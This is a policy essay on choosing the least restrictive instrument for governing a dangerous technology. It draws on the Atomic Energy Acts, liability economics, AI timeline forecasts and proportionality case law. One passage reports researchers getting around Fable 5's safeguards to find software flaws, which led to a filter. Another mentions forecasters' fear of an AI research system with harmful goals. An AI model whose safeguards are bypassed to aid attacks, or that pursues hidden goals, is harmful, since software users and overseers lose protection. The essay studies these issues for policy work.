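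Under the Act, anyone who illegally made or possessed fissionable material faced up to five years in prison. Anyone who did so, or disclosed restricted data, with intent to injure the United States faced death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. The secrecy offences applied only to people who meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who had reason to believe the data would be used that way. The Attorney General had to direct each prosecution personally.

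According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon's original bill reflected the Manhattan Project scientists' emphasis on research and openness, and Congress added the heavy punishments at the last minute. The House of Representatives was more willing to threaten spies than to limit property rights. Newman and Miller note that it voted for the death penalty for disclosing secrets but at one stage also adopted patent rules that would have let inventors publish them.

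### How a company could get a licence

Section 7 of the Act set out a procedure for lifting the ban on industrial use one use at a time. When the Commission believed a civilian use had become practical, it had to write a report on the facts and on the use's likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President then sent the report to Congress. The Commission could license companies for that use only after Congress had been in session for another ninety days, and only if Congress had not passed a law against it.

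If Congress did nothing, the use became lawful. Opponents would have needed to win a vote in both houses to keep the ban, whereas under many licensing laws they need only persuade an agency to delay. Congress would also have received an assessment of the technology before many people had invested in it. Getting such information in time is difficult, a problem described by the Collingridge dilemma. After the ninety days, the Commission had to offer non-exclusive, fixed-term licences, which it could revoke. It also had to refuse or limit a licence that might help someone build a monopoly.

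The procedure had two serious weaknesses. It began only when the Commission judged a use practical, and no company could require the Commission to make that judgment. Congress also forbade section 7 licences for any activity that produced fissionable material along the way. Most designs for power reactors did this, because a reactor that contains ordinary uranium turns some of it into plutonium. Such a reactor was legally a production plant, which the government had to own. The procedure was therefore of little use for nuclear power, the most important civilian application.

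### The bill that Congress rejected

Congress could have passed a more restrictive law. The War Department began planning for control of atomic energy in 1944, and its planning led to the May-Johnson bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in the fall of 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum, the bill would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over further development and allowed only limited non-profit research. Its sponsors hoped to pass it quickly, but most of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it. Some of them asked the Chicago law professor Edward Levi for help, and he objected that the government would be judging how best to carry out research.

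Truman withdrew his support, and McMahon introduced his substitute on December 20, 1945. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the bill's security provisions were weak, wanted more military members, and objected to civilians having custody of the weapons. The final Act was a compromise, with a civilian commission and a committee of officers who could appeal to the President through the civilian heads of their departments.

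The two bills differed over who would run the programme and how free researchers would be, but not much over private ownership. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) reported that September that McMahon's first bill had also banned private exploitation. The long debate therefore produced lighter restrictions on scientists but never seriously tested whether industry needed such heavy ones.

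The debate harmed the programme, which, according to Mazuzan and Walker, lost staff and momentum and postponed construction before the Commission took it over on December 30, 1946. But the Army kept control of the plants in the meantime, so Congress could spend most of a year improving the bill without giving private buyers a chance to acquire bomb material. The same delay would have been much more dangerous for a legislature without such an interim arrangement.

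### Whether licensing private owners would have worked

The obvious lighter option in 1946 was to let companies own fissionable material and reactors under licence, with inspections. To count as a less restrictive alternative, licensing would have had to keep bomb material out of dangerous hands as effectively and as quickly as the government monopoly did.

Licensing probably would not have been enough to protect the fissionable material itself. Inspectors who count plutonium at a private plant may discover that some is missing only after somebody has taken it, and the amount needed for a bomb is small enough to hide. Licensing would also have taken longer to set up than a monopoly, which the government already had. The Commission would have had to write standards, hire inspectors and check applicants while its five members were still waiting for the Senate to confirm them.

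The monopoly also took little from anyone in 1946. The government had paid for the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and few private owners had any fissionable material to lose. Those who did were entitled to just compensation and could sue if they thought the payment too low. Union Carbide ran the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and General Electric ran Hanford, both as contractors, but they could not own the facilities, sell the product or use what they had learned in a business of their own.

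A licence was a more realistic option for reactors. The government could have kept ownership of the fuel and any plutonium while letting a company own the reactor. The danger of bombs did not clearly rule this out in 1946, and Truman leaned towards it in his letter to McMahon. But it would have made little practical difference at first, because nobody had a finished design for a power reactor and the Commission wanted the available uranium for weapons.

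The Act became more restrictive in practice as more companies wanted to do what it forbade. In June 1950 David Lilienthal, who had just left office as the Commission's first chairman, complained in *Collier's* magazine that the American government owned atomic energy as completely as the Soviet government owned any industry. He wanted Congress to repeal the Act. The same summer, Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company offered to build reactors at the company's expense to make electricity for the public and plutonium for the government. The Commission responded in January 1951 with a programme that let selected companies study its secret reactor data and propose designs. Plutonium was still as dangerous as it had been in 1946, but by then a government monopoly on reactors was hard to defend as the least restrictive option.

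### The move to licensing in 1954

Truman presented the monopoly as temporary. In July 1948 he said that private enterprise must hold back until people understood the technology better and had devised safeguards (Truman Library, 1948). But the Act had no sunset clause and set no date or test for deciding when those conditions had been met, so nothing in it required Congress to revise it. The Act's first amendment, in July 1948, only extended the commissioners' terms of office (Udell, 1976, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*).

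The change came once several interests supported it. By 1953 the technology for power stations existed, companies wanted access to it, and Dwight Eisenhower's new administration favoured private business. More than fifty people testified at congressional hearings that summer. Mazuzan and Walker doubt that the country's need for electricity created much urgency, because conventional fuel was plentiful and the need for atomic power seemed at least a generation away. Fear of losing prestige to the Soviet Union mattered more. One commissioner warned that countries short of power would gravitate towards whichever side won a "nuclear power race".

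Eisenhower signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* on August 30, eight years after Truman signed the first Act. The new Act let companies own reactors under licence. Its drafters took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, under which the government licensed broadcasters. The government kept title to the fissionable material, even though the Commission thought this impractical once companies owned the reactors. The congressional committee handling the bill believed that Congress would never let private owners hold enough material for a weapon. Congress allowed private ownership of the material in 1964.

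In 1946, Congress could have considered the arrangement it adopted in 1954, which kept a government monopoly on the material that makes bombs but licensed reactors to produce electricity. The old restriction had given government contractors a head start over other companies. To keep that from becoming a new restriction, for five years Congress required the holders of important patents to license them to competitors.

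Congress gave much less thought to safety. The 1954 Act refers repeatedly to protecting public health and safety, but Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of what that meant. Committee reports noted that in 1946 the country had little experience with the health hazards of atomic plants, and concluded that by 1954 private companies could take part without endangering the public. Congress left the safety standards to the Commission, which also had the job of promoting the industry. How much the new law restricted companies would therefore depend mostly on rules the Commission had not yet written.

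### What the bomb had already shown

The Atomic Energy Act is only a partial precedent for pre-emptive governance, because by August 1946 Congress knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. No private owner had ever made one, so Congress was still acting before the event it feared, but it had to predict only who might cause the harm and how.

Harms from civilian atomic energy, such as accidents at power stations or upheaval in the economy, were conjectural. Congress addressed them with lighter measures, including safety standards, inspections, revocable licences and the report under section 7. The Act's bans are therefore not a precedent for a ban on purely conjectural grounds.

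This limits what the Act can teach about AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich repeats the common objection that Hiroshima and Nagasaki demonstrated the horrors of nuclear war, while nothing similar has demonstrated an existential threat from AI. But she thinks it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of them believed they could not stop it, and the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as the future of AI does to policymakers today. The objection is sound to the extent that supporters of a monopoly on AI must look for evidence of its danger, whereas Congress already had such evidence about nuclear weapons in 1946. It does not settle whether the evidence about AI exists.

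The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 Act as the better model because it combined private development with a single federal regulator. It leaves out two advantages that Congress had in 1954: the regulator had already run the technology for eight years, and the government still owned the fuel. If a licensed company had misbehaved, the Commission could have taken the fuel back. A law that copied only the licences would lack this more restrictive control.

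### Whether strict control cost lives

Neither critics nor defenders of strict nuclear control can prove their case by pointing to the 1946 Act. Critics such as Winter and Bullock blame strict control for hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, while defenders reply that it protected the public from bombs and radiation.

The Act probably delayed civilian power a little. It kept reactor data from companies that wanted them, and an industrial advisory group asked the Commission in the late 1940s to publish more. But there were other obstacles. Lilienthal said in 1947 that atomic power lay far in the future, uranium was short, and the government put weapons first. Even in 1953, when the Commission decided to build a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, private industry was not prepared to pay for it, so the government did.

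Shippingport had a capacity of sixty megawatts, enough to make about 526 million kilowatt-hours a year at full power. If coal smoke kills 25 people for every billion kilowatt-hours, then by a rough calculation each year's delay of one such plant would cause about 13 deaths. A law would have to keep a hundred plants of a thousand megawatts each from running for about nine years to cause 200,000 deaths on the same assumption. No law could have had that effect in 1950, because nobody could yet build even one plant of that size.

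If strict control did cause deaths on that scale, most of them must be due to what happened after 1954, when utilities could build large reactors but needed licences. Licensing may have prevented more construction than the monopoly did, even though it looks much less restrictive on paper, because it applied to an industry that was ready to build. It is hard to say how much more, since construction costs, demand for electricity and public opposition also affected how many reactors utilities ordered.

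Whether government control protected the public is equally hard to measure. No private person built an atomic bomb while the monopoly lasted, as Congress wanted, but that might have been true without the law, because making the material for a bomb required plants on the scale of Oak Ridge and Hanford. The monopoly protected people from radiation released by careless companies, but not from radiation released by the government. The radioactive fallout that alarmed the public in the mid-1950s came from bomb tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

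## Listing the instruments and how long each takes to work

In 1946 Congress could begin with one of the most restrictive legal instruments, a state monopoly, because the Army already held the nuclear plants. Legislatures rarely start with that much control over a new technology, so they have to consider how long each instrument would take to work as well as how much it would forbid.

### Ten instruments

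The table lists ten common instruments, roughly from least to most restrictive. The lead times are estimates that assume the legislature has to pass a new statute.

| Instrument | What it forbids | What the government needs | What harm it can and cannot prevent | Usual lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Nothing | A few experts to help write them | Mistakes that willing companies would like to avoid, but nothing done by a company that refuses to join | Weeks to a year |
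| Public disclosure | Operating without publishing certain facts | Few staff, since journalists and rivals do much of the checking | Harm that customers or investors would stop if they knew of it, but not harm from buyers who want the dangerous feature | 1 to 2 years |
| Reporting to government | Keeping certain facts from officials | Staff who can understand the reports and keep them secret | None by itself, though officials can act sooner | 1 to 2 years |
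| Outside audit | Operating without an independent inspection | Qualified auditors and something definite for them to check | Faults that an inspector can find, but not faults that nobody can test for | 2 to 3 years |
| Liability and insurance | Nothing in advance, but whoever causes harm must pay | Courts, and insurers who can price the risk | Harm that a company can foresee and pay for, but not harm far larger than its assets | 1 to 2 years, and longer for the first judgments |
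| Binding safety standards | Unsafe ways of doing the activity | Engineers who know which ways are safe | Known kinds of failure, but not new ones | 2 to 7 years |
| Licensing | The activity, until an authority approves it | The same engineers, and staff to judge each application | Harm from unfit applicants, but not from people who work in secret | At least as long as a standard |
| Moratorium | The activity, for a time | Inspectors who can recognise the activity | Harm during that time, but not afterwards or abroad | Days to a year |
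| Ban | The activity, permanently | Inspectors who can recognise the activity | Harm from open activity at home, but not from secret or foreign activity | Days to a year |
| State monopoly | Private ownership | An organisation able to run the technology | Private misuse, but not the government's own accidents | About a year if the government already has the plants, otherwise many years |

Safety standards and licensing, in the middle of the list, take the longest to start working. Officials have to know which versions of an activity are safe before they can write a standard or judge a licence application, and with a new technology they usually have to find that out first. A ban takes less time because officials only have to recognise the activity to enforce it.

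The number of staff needed to enforce a law depends largely on how many people it covers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that only a few firms build frontier models, so a government could oversee them without a huge increase in staff. But Ball also notes that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them, and inspectors can't apply a safety test that nobody has invented, however few companies they oversee.

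### Why the order is only rough

A narrow ban can restrict people less than a broad licensing rule, and American export law has examples of both. The Institute for Law & AI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a 2023 rule that stopped Nvidia from selling two of its chips, the A800 and the H800, to China. Under another rule, every American person and organisation needs a licence before "supporting" the development of missiles or of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The regulations define support as any contract, service or job that the person knows may help in any way. This licensing rule covers far more people and kinds of conduct than the chip ban, which applied to a few products and one destination.

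Voluntary agreements can also be very restrictive. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President direct industry for national defence, also lets the President sponsor agreements between companies and protect those companies from antitrust suits. The memo suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to pause increases in the size of their training runs. No law would force them to join, but the agreement might stop more work than most binding safety standards.

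Conditions on government contracts are hard to place in the list. A company can avoid them by turning down the government's money. But if the government also forbids its contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions, refusing becomes much more expensive.

How restrictive a law is also depends on which part of an industry it regulates. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide to AI legislation, that measures are less targeted the further upstream they apply. A limit on chips affects everything people do with them, while a rule about medical chatbots affects only those chatbots. A legislature therefore has to compare the actual scope and duration of the drafts in front of it, because an instrument's name is a poor guide to either.

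### Liability after harm or regulation before it

Liability lets people go ahead and makes them pay for any harm they cause. It can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid one. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation prevents harm better.

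The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the danger. A company usually understands its own product better than an official does, which favours liability, because the company can then choose the cheapest effective precaution. An agency that collects accident reports from a whole industry may know more than any single company, which favours regulation. Regulation is also favoured when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might never be sued because victims don't learn who hurt them or learn only after the company has closed. Administrative costs tend to favour liability, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike.

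For frontier AI, only some of these conditions favour liability. The companies know more than the government, which favours it. Liability usually saves administrative costs, but here the saving is small because there are few companies to inspect. For ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving one customer bad advice, the victim can sue and the company can pay. For the largest harms the company can't pay, and this matters more than the other conditions.

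Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. It would save society an expected $5 billion a year (0.5% × $1 trillion), so it is well worth taking. But the company can lose at most $50 billion in court, so the precaution saves it only $250 million a year. A company that cared only about money would not take it. If the possible damage doubled to $2 trillion, the precaution would still save the company only $250 million a year.

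Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it would owe. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. However, some frontier models belong to companies that could pay $100 billion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter them even where it would not deter a start-up.

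A legislature can require insurance, which makes more money available to pay victims and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company. In the example, if the insurer adjusted its premiums to match the risk, a policy covering another $50 billion would raise the value of the precaution to $500 million, half its cost. Insurers also refuse some risks. The Institute for Law & AI adds that strict liability rules in one country may push developers to another, where victims would struggle to collect.

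A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make all frontier AI companies jointly responsible for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. It copies the American state associations through which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. If the example had five companies of equal size, together they could lose $250 billion, and the precaution would save them a combined $1.25 billion a year. That is more than the precaution costs, so the other four would have a reason to press the careless company to take it. They might not be able to, since rivals do not normally let each other inspect their laboratories.

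In addition to ability to pay, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers the difficulties posed by the race for market share and the optimism of the industry's founders. A founder who thinks an accident is almost impossible will spend little to prevent one, even if the company could pay for the damage in full.

Regulation has its own weakness because regulators lack information, so Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Under Ball's proposal, by contrast, a developer that volunteered for certification by a private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This exchange would benefit the public only if the certifier prevented more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

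California has moved away from liability. In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law that, unlike the bill he had vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on making companies liable for harm (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). It also caps financial penalties at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of the precaution in the example.

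### How long recent measures took

The first four measures in this table needed a new statute or rule. In the rest, officials used powers they already had.

| Measure | Starting point | When it took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement of duties on general-purpose AI models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| Average US workplace safety standard, 1981 to 2010 | Start of the agency's work | Final standard | Over 7 years |
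| Colorado's AI Act | Enactment, May 2024 | June 2026 at the earliest | At least 25 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| US reporting duty for developers of frontier models | President's order, October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months |
| US ban on exporting A800 and H800 chips to China | Announcement, 17 October 2023 | The same month | A few days |
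| US order suspending foreign access to two AI models | Order, 12 June 2026 | The same day | Hours |

The European Commission proposed its AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Governments agreed to add some at the end of 2022, but the Commission could not enforce them until more than three and a half years later. About two years of that delay came after the Act entered into force in August 2024, while officials and companies prepared.

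The technology may have changed by the time a law of this kind applies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives the example of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model belongs to the group it treats as most dangerous if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Lawmakers chose that measure when developers improved models mainly by making the initial training run larger. Developers have since found other ways to improve them, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and a count of training operations may miss these.

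More efficient algorithms also make a computing threshold outdated. Ball estimated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about 400 percent more efficient each year, so developers could get the same result a year later with a fifth of the computing. If that continued for three years, they could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with less than a hundredth of that number. Ball himself worries that the threshold would also come to cover smaller firms that cannot afford to comply, because ordinary models are using more computing too. He recommends regulating the leading companies instead of particular models, since companies change more slowly.

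The figure for workplace standards comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and found that the quickest standard took fifteen months and the slowest nineteen years. In ordinary American rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers them and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least thirty days later. Each step gives the people whom the rule would restrict a chance to point out mistakes, so a legislature that shortens the process gives up some of that protection.

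Colorado's lawmakers passed their AI Act in May 2024 but postponed it. The Act requires developers to take reasonable care that systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, do not discriminate. As of March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein reported that its duties would not begin before June. California's law was much quicker, partly because it mainly requires large developers to describe risks and safeguards they already know about. But the legislature had spent most of 2024 on the bill that Newsom vetoed, so the whole effort took nearly two years.

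### Acting under existing powers

Officials can move quickly when a legislature has already given them the power. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one on August 26, 2022, about certain chips bound for China and Russia, and the requirement applied immediately.

The speed can be misleading because it does not include the time officials spend deciding what to do. In October 2022 the department issued a broader rule on chip exports. Nvidia then redesigned its chips to stay just within the limits and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to China. The department closed the gap with a 2023 rule. Although that rule took effect a few days after it was announced, more than a year had passed since the 2022 rule.

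Fast action can also affect people it was not aimed at. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 that afternoon. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

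Officials were responding to a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and that the government lifted the controls on June 30. The filter was far less restrictive than the shutdown, but it took about two weeks to build, while the shutdown took a few hours. Anthropic also says that weaker models could find the same flaws. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the shutdown prevented very little.

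The government had a lighter arrangement, but it was new and voluntary. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) reports that President Trump had signed an order ten days earlier under which developers could let officials examine their most advanced systems for up to a month before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which left it available to some users.

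The letter to Nvidia was as fast as the order to Anthropic but much more precise. The department had licensed chip exports for years, so its staff knew how to describe the chips and their destinations. The value of such preparation is also the argument for standby powers, which a legislature enacts in advance for use only if a stated condition is met.

Other existing powers cover only part of the AI industry. The Institute for Law & AI's memo surveys eleven groups of them and concludes that, even combined, they could not provide a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models.

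- Export controls generally do not apply to software that anyone can freely download, so they cannot stop a developer from publishing an open model.
- Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President can regulate or forbid transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals, but not purely domestic ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices and has obtained settlements that forced some to delete models. It works case by case, however, and has little experience with threats such as weapons.
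- The Communications Act of 1934 might allow a President to close data centres in a national emergency, but no President has used that power and courts might not accept it.

A President can issue an executive order quickly, but a successor can revoke it quickly too. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

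### The selection rule

The principle of choosing the least restrictive instrument that works in time can be written as a formula:

minimise *R*(*i*), subject to *L*(*i*) ≤ *T* and *E*(*i*) ≥ *G*

Here *i* stands for any instrument on the list, *R* is its restrictiveness and *L* is its lead time. *T* is the time left before the deadline, *E* is the share of the expected harm that the instrument would prevent once it was working, and *G* is the share that the legislature has decided it must prevent. *E* has to describe the technology as it will be at the deadline, because a computing threshold that would cover every dangerous model today may cover few in three years.

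The next table applies the rule to invented numbers, with a target of preventing 80 percent of the expected harm. Restrictiveness runs from 0 to 100. This is a simplification because a law's different burdens do not really add up to one number.

| Instrument | Lead time (months) | Harm prevented | Restrictiveness | 36 months left | 12 months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 3 | 10% | 2 | Too weak | Too weak |
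| Public disclosure | 12 | 20% | 5 | Too weak | Too weak |
| Reporting to government | 12 | 30% | 8 | Too weak | Too weak |
| Outside audit | 24 | 60% | 15 | Too weak | Too weak and too late |
| Liability and insurance | 18 | 45% | 20 | Too weak | Too weak and too late |
| Binding safety standard | 30 | 85% | 30 | **Chosen** | Too late |
| Licensing | 34 | 90% | 45 | Would work | Too late |
| Moratorium | 6 | 90% | 65 | Would work | **Chosen** |
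| Ban | 6 | 95% | 85 | Would work | Would work |
| State monopoly | 30 | 95% | 95 | Would work | Too late |

With 36 months left, the legislature would choose the binding safety standard. With 12 months left and the same danger, the standard and the licence would take too long to tailor. Only the moratorium and the ban, which stop the activity altogether, would work and arrive in time. The legislature would therefore choose the moratorium, which is more than twice as restrictive as the standard on this scale.

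A legislature can cause the same result by delaying. If it started with 36 months and spent seven arguing, the remaining 29 would be too few to get the standard ready. Opponents of regulation who delay a safety standard may therefore end up with a moratorium. If the government had already prepared tests and drafted rules, cutting the standard's lead time to 12 months, the legislature could choose the standard even with the shorter deadline.

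The choice of law depends on the legislature's target as much as on the date. A legislature content to prevent 30 percent of the harm could choose reporting whether it had 36 months left or 12, since reports would begin just within 12 months. If it wanted to prevent 60 percent, it would choose outside audits with 36 months left but would still need the moratorium with 12.

Combining instruments may prevent more harm than using one alone. If audits and liability worked independently, audits would prevent 60 percent of the harm and liability would prevent 45 percent of the rest, for a total of 78 percent, just short of the target. In practice they would probably prevent less, because a company that hid a fault from its auditor might also escape a lawsuit over it.

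Sometimes no instrument qualifies. With four months left, for example, only the voluntary standards would be ready, and they would be far too weak. The legislature would then have to accept a lower target or rely on officials' existing powers.

### How far forecasts of the deadline differ

The hardest number to estimate is usually *T*. For frontier AI, forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things.

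The shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and models of AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. It defines this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

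The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median AI expert on its panel expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with a successful record, in 2047. Under the institute's demanding definition, a system had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

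These forecasts are more compatible than their dates suggest, because a system could replace the best human AI researchers before it could do the work of every lawyer and accountant at an acceptable price. A legislature also cannot infer from either date when harm will occur. Lifland and colleagues fear that a company might use an AI system that does research and has harmful goals to build still more powerful systems. A law against that danger would have to be working before such a system exists. The timing of a law against power cuts caused by faulty AI may depend little on either milestone.

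In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts and superforecasters directly about harm. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent. Both groups thought that if such an event occurred, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031 and an even chance it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

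The pace of AI has surprised both groups of forecasters. In the institute's April and May survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model. They call their analysis of the model's errors highly preliminary, so their dates may well move again, and a legislature can't redraft a safety standard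 each time that happens.

If Congress began legislating in December 2026 and took as long as the European Union did, enforcement would start in March 2032, more than four years after the period in which Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers. A disclosure law that took as long as California's would take effect at the end of 2027. That might also be too late for superhuman AI researchers, but it would be before most of the harm events that the institute's panel expects.

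The binding safety standard in the invented example would take until June 2029. The panel estimates that a quarter of the risk of a major harm event comes by 2031. If that quarter is spread evenly over the five years, half of it, or about 12.5 percent of the total risk, comes before the standard is ready. The standard would then prevent about 74 percent of the expected harm (85% × 87.5%), slightly below the target of 80 percent. To meet the target with the standard alone, the legislature would have to be at least 94 percent sure that the harm would not come before the standard was ready.

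A legislature that trusted the panel might reasonably accept 74 percent, because gaining a few more points would mean halting an entire industry for two years. If it trusted Lifland and colleagues and feared a harm that would closely follow the first superhuman AI researcher, the standard would come at least a year and a half too late and prevent almost none of that harm.

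## Testing whether a lighter instrument would do

The selection rule needs an estimate of how much harm each instrument would prevent, and a company facing a ban will dispute the estimates that count against it. Courts and trade tribunals have settled such disputes for decades. Most start from the idea that a government shouldn't use a heavy measure where a lighter one would do, yet they have reached opposite results on similar facts. In 1991 an American court struck down most of a ban on asbestos because the government had not ruled out lighter controls. Ten years later an international tribunal upheld a French ban on asbestos despite much the same objection.

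### Proportionality in European Union law

Judges in the European Union apply the principle of proportionality in three steps. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less onerous measure would achieve the aim. Finally, its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

The Court of Justice applied all three steps to a ban on livestock hormones in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as *Fedesa*. In 1988 the Council, which represents the member governments, had banned farmers from giving their animals five hormones. Drug companies and their trade association argued that the ban was unsuitable, because inspectors could not distinguish added hormones from natural ones and farmers would turn to a dangerous black market. They also argued that the ban was unnecessary, because information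 and advice would reassure consumers, and that it cost traders too much.

The judges rejected all three arguments. Inspectors had other ways to catch offenders, and nobody disputed the Council's claim that a partial ban would need expensive and unreliable checks. Labels on meat could not have achieved the Council's aims, which included removing trade barriers caused by different national hormone laws. The judges also thought these aims important enough to justify heavy losses for some traders.

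The companies lost on necessity largely because the Council had defined its aims broadly. Labels might well have reassured shoppers, but they would have left the national laws as different as before. A legislature can rule out almost any alternative by describing its aim so that only its preferred measure could achieve it. The test is therefore of little use unless the legislature states its aim as a harm to prevent, such as illness from hormone residues, rather than as the absence of hormones.

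The Court of Justice also reviewed the ban lightly. Because the Council had wide discretion over farm policy, the judges would annul the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". They did not examine the companies' evidence that the hormones were safe. They let the Council decide because national authorities disagreed about the danger.

A lower EU court examined the science more closely in 2002, when it upheld a ban on four antibiotics used in feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to people, so that related medicines would stop working. Nobody had proved such a link when the Council adopted the ban, according to the press release *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002). Pfizer, the only producer of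 virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics, sued. The EU's scientific committee had found too little evidence against virginiamycin and had not advised withdrawing it.

The judges held that a government may not act on mere conjecture or insist on zero risk, and that it must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. The Council could still reject the scientific committee's advice if it examined the committee's reasoning carefully and impartially, and it could decide for itself how much risk was acceptable.

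The ban was fairly narrow, which helped. Four other growth promoters stayed legal, and a British minister told Parliament that none of them was related to antibiotics used as medicines (Hansard, 1999). Farmers therefore lost only the products that might endanger human medicine.

The lawsuit could still have delayed the ban for more than three years. The ban took effect on July 1, 1999, and the judges did not decide the case until September 2002. Pfizer and another producer, Alpharma, had asked the court to suspend the ban in the meantime. The Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) announced on June 30 that the court's president had refused, because economic interests could not outweigh public health. Had the president agreed, the companies could have kept selling the antibiotics until the ruling, even though they eventually lost. A legislature that calculates an instrument's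 lead time therefore has to allow for a judge who suspends the law during a lawsuit.

Because EU judges review legislation so lightly, much depends on whether lawmakers apply the test themselves, as the treaties require. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) cites a protocol that requires drafters to minimise the burden on businesses and citizens and keep it proportionate to the aim. Ebers, whose paper received funding from a technology industry association, argues that the EU's AI Act ignores the benefits of risky systems and relies on little empirical evidence.

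### Strict scrutiny in the United States

American courts apply their hardest test, strict scrutiny, mainly to laws that restrict fundamental rights, such as laws that restrict speech based on its content. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In free speech cases, this includes proving that no less restrictive means would serve that interest. Courts don't apply this test to most business regulation, which they uphold if the legislature could have had any rational reason for it.

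The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) shows how much the burden of proof matters. Pictures and sound from sexually explicit cable channels sometimes leaked into the homes of people who had not subscribed. In 1996 Congress ordered cable operators to scramble these channels completely or show them only when children were unlikely to be watching. Most operators chose to show them only late at night, so even adult subscribers could not watch during the day. The statute also let any household have a channel blocked on request.

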